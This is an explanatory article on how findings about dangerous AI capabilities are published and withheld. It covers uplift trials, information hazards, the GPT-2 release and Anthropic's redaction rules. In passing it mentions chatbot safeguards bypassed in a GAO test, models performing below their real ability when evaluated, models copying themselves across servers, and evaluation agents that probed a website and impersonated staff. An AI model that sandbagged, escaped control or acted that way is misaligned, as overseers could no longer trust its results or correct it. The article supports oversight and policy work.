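# Norms for publishing and discussing analyses of dangerous AI capabilities

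## What is an analysis of a dangerous AI capability, and who publishes one?

An analysis of a dangerous AI capability assesses whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. Most such analyses cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable built so far. They usually rely on dangerous-capability evaluations, tests in which a model, or a person working with one, attempts a harmful task or a harmless stand-in for it. AI companies run these tests on their own models, and independent evaluators, government institutes and academics run others. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

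Once an analysis is finished, somebody has to decide who sees the results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, notes that developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, while outsiders often learn little of this. Publishing an analysis gives outsiders more of this knowledge, but it can also add to the danger, because a true finding may help someone cause harm (an "information hazard"). The norms in this field are the habits, company policies and laws that people use to decide which findings go to whom.

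### The dangers under test

Many large developers now publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company tests for severe risks and what it does about them. Sixteen companies promised one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

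Three dangers are most common in the twelve: help with biological weapons (often grouped with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones), cyberattack and, in six of them, the automation of AI research. The danger from automated research is indirect. A model able to do expert research could speed up AI development, so that the other dangers would arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare. Companies vary more in how they treat loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way back. xAI and Naver name it explicitly. Google DeepMind has a category for misalignment, a model's tendency to act against what people intend, and the start-up Magic looks for models that could copy themselves across servers and keep themselves running.

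Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the company says it needs stronger safeguards. Most of the biological thresholds are based on uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful or sensitive task with a model than with the tools they had before. But the companies use different baselines. In the versions METR quotes, a model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a plain reading, a model that is dangerous but no more so than its competitors could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's.

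Companies also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) records changes since the company's previous such report to its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. "Below the threshold" therefore means little unless the reader knows which company's threshold it refers to, and which version.

### Four kinds of evidence

Many of the biological thresholds are based on the question of whether a chatbot would help a person with no laboratory training do the bench work needed to make a virus. Evaluators have studied this in several ways, and their answers differ more than one might expect.

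The cheapest way to gather evidence is to run a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that yields a score. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recount in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the best model outperformed 94% of expert virologists within their own specialities on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical troubleshooting questions. Every model gets the same questions, so scores can be compared between models and over time, but it is easy to read too much into them. Bengio and colleagues note that models can use shortcuts to reach the right option in a multiple-choice test, which inflates scores, and that in experiments some models have performed below their real ability when under evaluation, which lowers them. Even an accurate score doesn't measure how well a person can use the model. A beginner may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong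 answer.

In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and search for ways to make a model misbehave. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they got around the safeguards of all four and obtained usable information for planning an attack from each in less than 12 hours. GAO judged the plans largely viable, but added that a real attack's success would depend on circumstances beyond the information the platforms supplied. It also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms.

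Red-teaming can show that a model's safeguards can be bypassed, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that they hold, because testers with limited access or resources often miss flaws. Even when testers get a chatbot to answer a dangerous question, that doesn't establish whether the answer would help a novice in the lab.

A controlled uplift trial tests that directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that screen for dangerous content, so the trial measured how much the models could help a novice, not how much help the public versions would give. Over eight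 weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from.

The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

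The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to conclude that the models were no help. Hong and colleagues had planned it around success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them. The researchers later calculated that the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

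The other results lean mildly the opposite way. The group with AI models had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance). A larger share of that group also completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after the fact, which is a reason for caution, but it is more informative than the main measure because it draws on all five tasks.

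The trial also suggests why high benchmark scores did not carry over. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models lost confidence in them, while those without grew more confident that a model would have helped. On one task, participants with models ordered materials sooner, but they ordered the right ones only about as often as everyone else because the models often got specifics wrong. Heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells. This could mean that the models had little more to offer or that the novices never learned to get it out of them, and the results don't show which.

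The uplift study by Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices written, multiple-choice and programming problems in biology, some lasting up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models were largely of the same generation as those in the Boston trial, but all the work took place on a computer. The most likely explanation for the apparent contradiction between the two studies is that models of mid-2025 helped novices a great deal with answering questions about biology but rather little with doing it. A summary that cites only one of the studies will therefore overstate or understate how much the models helped.

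Even a good trial is not enough to judge risk. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which a real attacker would have to do, but they also warn that their figures may underestimate the worst case, given newer models, better tools and more practised users. An argued risk assessment is a document that sets out the reasoning from such evidence to a conclusion about risk. Its structured form is called a safety case, which sets out an argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting.

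Some companies now do this for all their models at once in a risk report, a periodic document that argues how much risk the models pose as a whole, after safeguards. Anthropic's August report bases its case about misaligned models on eight numbered claims, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In a later section on limitations, Anthropic concedes that those capabilities might be stronger than it believes. This format lets critics see which claim to attack, but the argument depends heavily on judgements such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which readers can check only as far as the company publishes the evidence and reasoning behind them.

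### Who publishes, and for whom

Companies are the main publishers, largely because they do so much of the testing. In November 2026, much of it still took place inside the firms that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Companies release the results mostly in a system card, which some call a model card. This is a report published with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Risk reports are newer. Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now has a chapter on them, with rules for redaction and external review.

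Independent evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the security company Gray Swan also test models, but before a release they depend on the developer for access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators can often only query a model and read its outputs, with little technical information and days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such limited access makes it easier to miss a dangerous ability, and it can also lead evaluators to overstate one because they lack the time to rerun a doubtful test.

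UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies. Academics are the remaining group, though the groups overlap. A team from the company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities ran the computer-based uplift study. Gray Swan does private evaluations for AI developers as well as public ones, which it says it funds itself and controls editorially (Gray Swan, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the Boston trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. That board, made up of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, weighed the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design. These ties don't discredit the work, but "independent" covers a range of arrangements,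 and it is worth checking which one applies.

How much detail these publishers share depends on the audience. The public gets the least. Expert peers need enough of the method to check a result or build on it. Governments sometimes receive, or keep, material that nobody else sees. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, reported that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models and chose not to release it.

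Affected organisations are the audience people most easily forget, since they often don't know they are part of the audience until something happens. They can also be publishers. Epoch AI, a research group, published its own incident report, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), after agents from another organisation's evaluation probed its site and impersonated staff. The report describes three such events in October 2026. The agents reached no private data.

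### Four separate decisions

People debating openness in AI often conflate four decisions that a developer or evaluator can make separately: whether to release a model, whether to publish how the developer built it, whether to publish what it can do, and whether to publish how those capabilities were tested.

Releasing a model means making it available for others to use, study or modify. A developer can do this without explaining how the model was trained, and companies usually share little about their training data. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies can have legitimate reasons for this, such as intellectual property and security, but add that withholding the information can also hide the use of unlicensed material. A developer can also describe a model's abilities without releasing it. Anthropic's August risk report includes notes on how it covers models the company has not released.

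The distinction between results and test methods matters most for dangerous capabilities, and evaluators already make it when they publish. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of safety tests, with a report for each of 78 model releases. It reports that the safeguards of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon against chemical misuse have a 5.7% chance of failing within a single attempt. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of the training data for new models. In its November 2026 report, GAO described in general terms what its investigators had obtained, but it withheld the prompts and methods that got them past the safeguards and did not name individual platforms in the detailed findings.

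When a company withholds its method, even for a good reason, readers have to take a published percentage largely on trust. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders can interpret and validate the reported results more accurately if they know how the company ran its evaluations, including whether it tested a specially trained variant of the model.

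## When does publishing such an analysis add to the danger?

Withholding a finding makes it harder for others to check, so secrecy is justified only where publication would do real harm. Philosophers and AI researchers developed most of the ideas for judging when it would between 2011 and 2020, well before anyone ran uplift trials on chatbots.

### Kinds of information hazard

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified the many types of risk that come from spreading true information. Four of them matter for capability analyses.

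A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an AI evaluation, the equivalent would be a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, or the dangerous answer the model gave. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs. Sometimes just learning that something is possible helps, because the effort of attempting it then seems less likely to be wasted.

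An attention hazard arises when someone points to a danger that is already public. An attacker has to search through many possible ways to do harm, and a report that singles out the most potent ones shortens that search. The fact that information is already online is therefore a weaker defence of publication than it may seem. A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy, even if nobody has written it down as instructions. Bostrom's examples include a firm's way of organising its work and a bad role model. A detailed account of how evaluators broke a dangerous task into steps and equipped a model for each one could plausibly be copied in the same way.

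Data is much easier to redact than ideas. GAO dealt with the data hazard by withholding its investigators' prompts, but readers of its report still learn that the chatbots gave usable help. Saying nothing isn't a reliable answer either. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire, since an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

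Bostrom set out to catalogue these harms and did not estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of information. Almost any useful safety warning is an information hazard to some degree, so the label alone doesn't settle whether to withhold a finding.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five laboratories independently discover the same dangerous ability, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory wants to do the right thing but has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should publish. The finding stays private only if all five judge correctly, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten laboratories, it would be about 65%.

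Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of N holders independently has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In their model, nobody is selfish or biased, and p comes from honest error. Each holder's estimate of the value of acting is the true value plus a random error, and a holder acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each holder has about a 16% chance of wrongly acting. With four holders, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. The most optimistic holder effectively decides for everyone, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

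The example assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently, but real laboratories often don't. People who read the same papers and consult the same experts tend to make the same errors. If the five laboratories always erred together, the figure would fall from 41% back to 10%. Real cases probably lie in between.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. The simplest of the methods they suggest is for those who hold the information to share their data and reasoning with each other before anyone acts. This can fail because they may not know who the other holders are, and because they may disagree about whether to share the information at all.

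A holder can also correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to anyone, by assuming that their own estimate of the value of publishing is the most favourable in the group and asking whether publication would still look worthwhile. In one version of the model, a lone holder should publish on any positive estimate. With two holders, each should publish only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations of the estimation error, and with four, only if it exceeds 1. This requires some idea of how many other holders there are, and Bostrom and colleagues admit that people can rarely do the calculation in practice.

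"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers one remaining remedy, which is to defer to the group while keeping one's own opinion ("comply in action, defy in thought"). People who hold the information could follow an existing law or custom, take a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. In the example with five laboratories, a majority vote would wrongly lead to publication only if at least three of them erred, which has a chance of under 1%. Biology has precedents for this sort of restraint. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause work on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. Scientific journals later agreed to screen papers for information especially prone to misuse, after two studies that some people thought could help the makers of bioweapons.

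One cautious holder can also do damage by blocking a useful disclosure. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, so their principle covers blocking an initiative as well as starting one. If publication would do good but any one of five parties can veto it, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 41% chance that the finding stays secret.

Whether a finding is more likely to be wrongly published or wrongly withheld depends on how many people can publish it and how many can block it. A laboratory that keeps quiet can't stop four others from publishing the same result, so wrongful blocking mostly happens when several parties must all approve or when only one party has the finding. This is often the case for results about an unreleased model. The developer may be the only one who has them, in which case the unilateralist's curse as originally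 described doesn't arise, and each extra person who has to sign off makes silence more likely. After the model is released, anyone with access can test it, and the number of possible publishers rises quickly.

A broader objection to deferring to the majority comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most colleagues with the same clearance presumably thought a leak would do no good, and he would have stayed silent if he had deferred to them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that conformity would have improved history on balance, and an online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, builds on that concession.

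The paper gives three possible answers. People may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. The imaginary vote could include everyone whom the decision affects, and the public might well have sided with Ellsberg. Or scholars of past ages may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of unilateral action. The last answer is convincing, but if other pressures can cancel out the curse, the mathematics alone can't show whether a field publishes too much or too little. That also depends on what already holds people back, such as contracts and the fear of bad publicity.

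### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Publishing a finding may help people who would misuse it, but it may also help those who would protect against misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines which side gains more.

Their framework begins with whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another. If so, publication adds little to the danger. They insist on considering all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable. A state may employ researchers who could reproduce a result unaided, but many more people couldn't. They also reject the common excuse that some other group will publish soon. If every researcher reasoned like that, everything would be published, so they suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.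 This is also a rough remedy for the unilateralist's curse.

The danger also depends on whether attackers can use what they read. They have to find the research and understand it, and they may need money, equipment or skills that the paper doesn't provide. Sometimes they can use defensive knowledge too, for instance by studying a detector to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that the people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. An original insight mainly helps people who are already highly skilled, while working code helps the less skilled and a trained model helps those who couldn't afford to train one.

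The Boston trial measured something close to this ability to apply knowledge and found no clear gain from chatbots in laboratory work. This suggests that a paper requiring laboratory skills would have helped the novices in the trial little, even with a chatbot to explain it. More skilled readers might have gained much more from it.

Publication likewise helps defenders if they wouldn't have found the insight themselves and if it brings more people to work on a solution. A warning is most valuable when there are many hidden weaknesses and defenders don't know about this one, and it is redundant when there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology. Shevlane and Dafoe add that defenders against AI misuse will sometimes be large technology companies, which employ many researchers and could well have made the discovery first.

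Finally, the danger depends on whether a repair exists and can reach everyone who needs it. In computer security, a programmer can usually write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can often deliver it. This is largely why coordinated vulnerability disclosure makes sense, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a repair or a deadline. Flaws are harder to repair in other fields. In 2003 a security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. By his own account, the only completely effective remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks all over the world. Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case, since a blueprint for a centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against them.

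Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to patch than software. They cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the phone, exploiting people's trust in familiar voices, which is useful most of the time. Software that detects fake voices might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it widely could mean monitoring everyone's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

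They present the framework as one input to a decision because it leaves out every benefit of publication other than security, including scientific progress and the ability of outsiders to hold laboratories to account. They also wrote mainly about publishing techniques and models, whereas a capability analysis reports test results. By their reasoning, the balance could be better for test results on a model that people can reach only through a company's servers, because the company can strengthen its safeguards in one place. But if the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) are already public, nobody can recall the copies.

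### GPT-2

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding partly to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI described what the model could do but withheld the full version, the training data and the training code because it was worried about fake news, impersonation, and automated abuse and spam. It called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that others could reproduce the work. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard reported that academics in the field had reacted mostly negatively, with some claiming that the model was nothing special.

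OpenAI then released progressively larger versions over nine months, an approach known as staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, gives the models' sizes in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In earlier posts, OpenAI listed the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. Synced (2019), a technology news site, dated the final release to 5 November.

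| Date in 2019 | Model released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help researchers build detectors |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report and a standard agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a detection model |

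According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, more than five groups had told the lab by August that they had replicated GPT-2, and none had publicly released a full-size version. The company Hugging Face had withheld a large model of its own. Solaiman and colleagues recount that Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his replication but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

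The restraint ended later that month, when Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released a 1.5-billion-parameter replication of GPT-2, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling had done the work by adapting code from Grover, a similar model. Their write-up, *OpenGPT-2*, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied. On most test texts, their model predicted the next word about as well as GPT-2.

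This looks a lot like the unilateralist's curse, since several groups could publish and only one had to. But the curse concerns mistaken publication, and Gokaslan and colleagues argued that they were right to publish. If two students could replicate the model, many others could too, and they considered such models the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. Talking to each other is the first remedy that Bostrom and colleagues suggest, but the groups failed to do so. The Brown team tried several times to reach OpenAI's GPT-2 team about technical details, without success. OpenAI complained that it could rarely find out how far other groups' replications had got.

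OpenAI's research partners found some grounds for concern. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a detector in actual use would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

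OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers gave the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release it. OpenAI also admitted that it couldn't be aware of every threat. Solaiman and colleagues had been watching public forums, where they could observe amateurs and moderately skilled programmers but not state-backed groups. They found people discussing misuse and thought that media attention after the first announcement had prompted it. If so, OpenAI's public warning created a small attention hazard, though apparently a harmless one, since the discussions had declined by mid-May and the people involved showed little technical understanding.

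The nine months of GPT-2's staged release passed with little sign of misuse, perhaps because the delay gave people time to prepare, or perhaps because the model was never dangerous enough to need one. Shevlane and Dafoe note that Salesforce published a similar model, CTRL, in full and at once. The Brown replication was also public from August, yet Solaiman and colleagues saw no significant move towards misusing language models. This gives some support to the second explanation, but both models came out months after OpenAI's first warning, and the monitoring could easily have missed the most skilled groups. By November, other developers had already released larger models, and OpenAI said it was finishing the staged release to give the community a complete test case.

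The lesson people most often take from the GPT-2 replication, that withholding is futile, doesn't easily apply to today's frontier models. Training one costs vastly more than the $50,000 replication did, so far fewer groups could copy it within months. Findings about what a released model can do are harder to withhold, since anyone with access to the model may be able to rediscover them easily. GPT-2 offers little evidence about withholding such findings, because OpenAI published the model's abilities from the start and the only dispute was over releasing the model itself.

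Staged release also works only if the developer can secure what it has not yet released. Stability AI tried a version of it in 2022, offering its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later.

### The toxic-molecule paper

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) more directly raises the question of whether to publish a finding. Two of the four researchers worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that used AI to look for medicines. The others were at King's College London and Spiez Laboratory, part of Switzerland's defence department. The organisers of an international security conference had asked the company to speak about how people might misuse such technology. Urbina and colleagues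 wrote that "a thought experiment evolved into a computational proof". Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reported that the company's software, after minor changes to make it seek toxicity, designed deadly molecules in under six hours.

The paper disclosed that the experiment had worked, how quickly, and, in outline, how the researchers had done it. They withheld the molecules the software had generated. In Bostrom's terms, they removed most of the data hazard and accepted the idea hazard, since their whole purpose was to tell people that this was possible. Press coverage then added an attention hazard, because headlines about chemical weapons reached many people who would never have opened *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

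Under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, there are reasons for and against this choice. Two points favour publication. The company had built its software for ordinary commercial work, so other firms with similar tools could probably have made the same discovery. The designs also existed only on a computer, and to make and use a substance, an attacker would still have needed skills and materials that the paper didn't supply. The lack of a quick fix counts against publication. The paper's proposals, listed by Hendrix in *Researchers warn AI for drug discovery could make biochemical weapons*, included more ethical training for science and computing students and a code of conduct under which companies would train staff and secure their technology. Such measures take years and require many organisations to act. Filippa Lentzos, one of the four, told Scientific American that the research could be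 "a useful springboard for policy development".

The case for publishing therefore depends on how many people in drug discovery had missed the danger. If most had, the warning was useful even without a fix. It seems plausible that most had, because Collaborations Pharmaceuticals produced its demonstration in response to an outside invitation, but one company's experience is weak evidence about an industry.

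The experiment shows that a tool nobody built for harm can have a dangerous ability, which is just as possible for general-purpose models. It is much weaker evidence of how far a chatbot would help a novice, because experts ran specialised software on a problem they already understood, and nobody measured whether an outsider could have done the same.

### The first rules

Some researchers had already concluded that case-by-case judgement wasn't enough. In November 2018, three months before the GPT-2 announcement, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted a policy of keeping most of its new results inside the organisation by default. Results would be released only if someone explicitly decided to do so, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety. MIRI, a non-profit in California, studied the theory of making advanced AI safe, and it feared that a better theoretical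 understanding of AI might also help others build dangerous systems sooner.

This reverses the usual burden of proof in science, where researchers publish unless there is a reason not to. It protects well against hasty release, but a useful result stays hidden whenever nobody argues for publishing it. Outsiders also lose most of their means of judging the quality of the work. A small institute with sympathetic donors can perhaps accept that, but it would be a strange default for a company that sells a model to the public and is the main source of information about the model's risks.

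OpenAI tried a middle course with GPT-2 by sharing the larger versions privately with research partners. Under its standard agreement, which Solaiman and colleagues summarise, partners had to submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. They also needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. On paper, this stopped OpenAI from blocking findings that were merely embarrassing, but OpenAI still decided what counted as a safety ground.

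In 2019 the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and campaign groups, began working with OpenAI on publication norms for the whole field. Some members tried out early versions. Salesforce, for example, used the draft process when deciding to publish CTRL. In 2021 the partnership issued six recommendations. It asked researchers to disclose more about their work in their papers and to make it normal to discuss the work's possible harms. It asked the heads of research groups to review those harms earlier in a project and to commend staff who identify them. It asked conferences and journals to make engagement with possible consequences part of peer review and to set up a separate process for papers that raise particular risks.

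Unlike MIRI, which had made secrecy the default, these recommendations kept publication as the default and encouraged researchers to consider harm before finishing a paper, when they could still change the project. The separate review process comes closest to what Bostrom and colleagues had in mind, because it moves the decision from a single enthusiastic team to a group. But the recommendations were voluntary and relied heavily on review by conferences and journals, which a company avoids if it publishes test results on its own website.

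*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" that would decide which outsiders get early access to models. Auditors chosen by the developer may worry that they won't be chosen again if their report is unflattering. A neutral board could remove that worry, or at least the appearance of it.

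## How does an AI company decide what to publish about its models' risks?

Each AI developer decides for itself what to tell the public about the dangers of its models, usually under a policy that it wrote and can rewrite. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary, is detailed enough to show how a risk report moves from draft to publication and who could object along the way. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

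### From draft to publication

Under this version, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and practices as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must include every model that was publicly available on that date. It must also include a model that only Anthropic's staff use if the company has determined that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research could significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research must always be included.

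Six months can be too long to wait, so Anthropic also has to publish an analysis of a single model in two situations. The first is when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, and it then has 30 days to publish.

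The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model is significantly riskier, and the policy sets no deadline for making that determination. If staff start using a new model on 1 September and the company makes the determination on 15 October, the analysis is due on 14 November, ten and a half weeks after the model went into use. An internal model whose main new danger was biological wouldn't trigger the rule. That makes some sense, since outsiders can't query a model they have no access to, but elsewhere in the policy Anthropic counts theft of a model's weights as a route to biological misuse.

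The meaning of "public" has already been disputed. Anthropic gave a group of "launch partners" access to its model Claude Mythos weeks before announcing the model and extending access to about 40 more organisations. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, an online critique, argues that the duty to publish arose when the launch partners got access, because no principled definition of a public release would include the 40 organisations but exclude the partners. Anthropic revised its rules on single-model analyses in May 2026, but version 3.4 still doesn't define public deployment.

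Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report. They ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence, and they usually consult trusted outsiders. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and deploying the models. The officer therefore helps approve the report while also interpreting the policy it has to satisfy.

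The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees can appoint board members, then receive the report, the decision and the internal criticism. They normally have no vote on the decision. But they must explicitly approve the report when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. This extra check is sensible because a company can always point to a competitor to make that argument.

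The finished report has to give a level of risk for each threat and overall, and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic has changed or suspended a safeguard it described in an earlier report, the next report should also disclose any noteworthy departure from that description and how it affected the level of risk. Outsiders can use these disclosures to compare one report with the next, though they still depend on Anthropic to notice the departures.

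### What Anthropic may leave out

Anthropic gives four reasons for redacting a report: to meet legal obligations, including contracts; to protect intellectual property; to withhold information that someone could use to cause harm; and to protect personal privacy. It says there may be others. Only the third concerns information hazards. Readers can't tell whether a redaction hides dangerous information or a trade secret unless Anthropic explains it.

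Since July, the policy has required Anthropic to disclose that each redaction exists. The company also aims to justify each one briefly, but warns that many of these justifications will be "very high-level". Anthropic believes its previous risk report, from February 2026, already met this standard. One entry in that report's contents list reads only "[Appendix redacted]", with no indication of the appendix's subject.

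Earlier documents used a somewhat stricter test. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 used nearly the same words. In a later report under version 3 of the policy, Anthropic still weighed commercial secrecy against public benefit but dropped "directly" from the misuse test.

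Version 3.4's list of reasons for redaction does not include a test that weighs the company's interests against the public's. The commercial reason extends to "other confidential business information", and the only general limit is that Anthropic will aim to minimise redactions. The test appears later, as one of the matters on which an external reviewer should comment, so nobody outside the company applies it if there is no external reviewer.

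Anthropic's staff see more than the public does. At least 200 employees receive the complete report, and everyone with ordinary clearance receives a version with minimal redactions. Until July, the policy promised the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance. Anthropic changed this because some information may be both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. The reason is plausible, but such information is what a critic would most want many people to see.

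All of these rules apply only to text removed from a draft, so they don't cover a finding that the author left out from the start, perhaps because it was embarrassing or because a redaction would have drawn attention to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August 2026 report moderately reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders have to make that presumption about any report a company writes on itself, however few redactions it has. Employees who know about an omitted finding are better placed to object.

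### When an outsider has to check

In an external review, an outside organisation reads a fuller version of the report and publishes its own assessment. Anthropic describes this as an experiment that it hopes to turn into regular practice. The policy requires external review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted".

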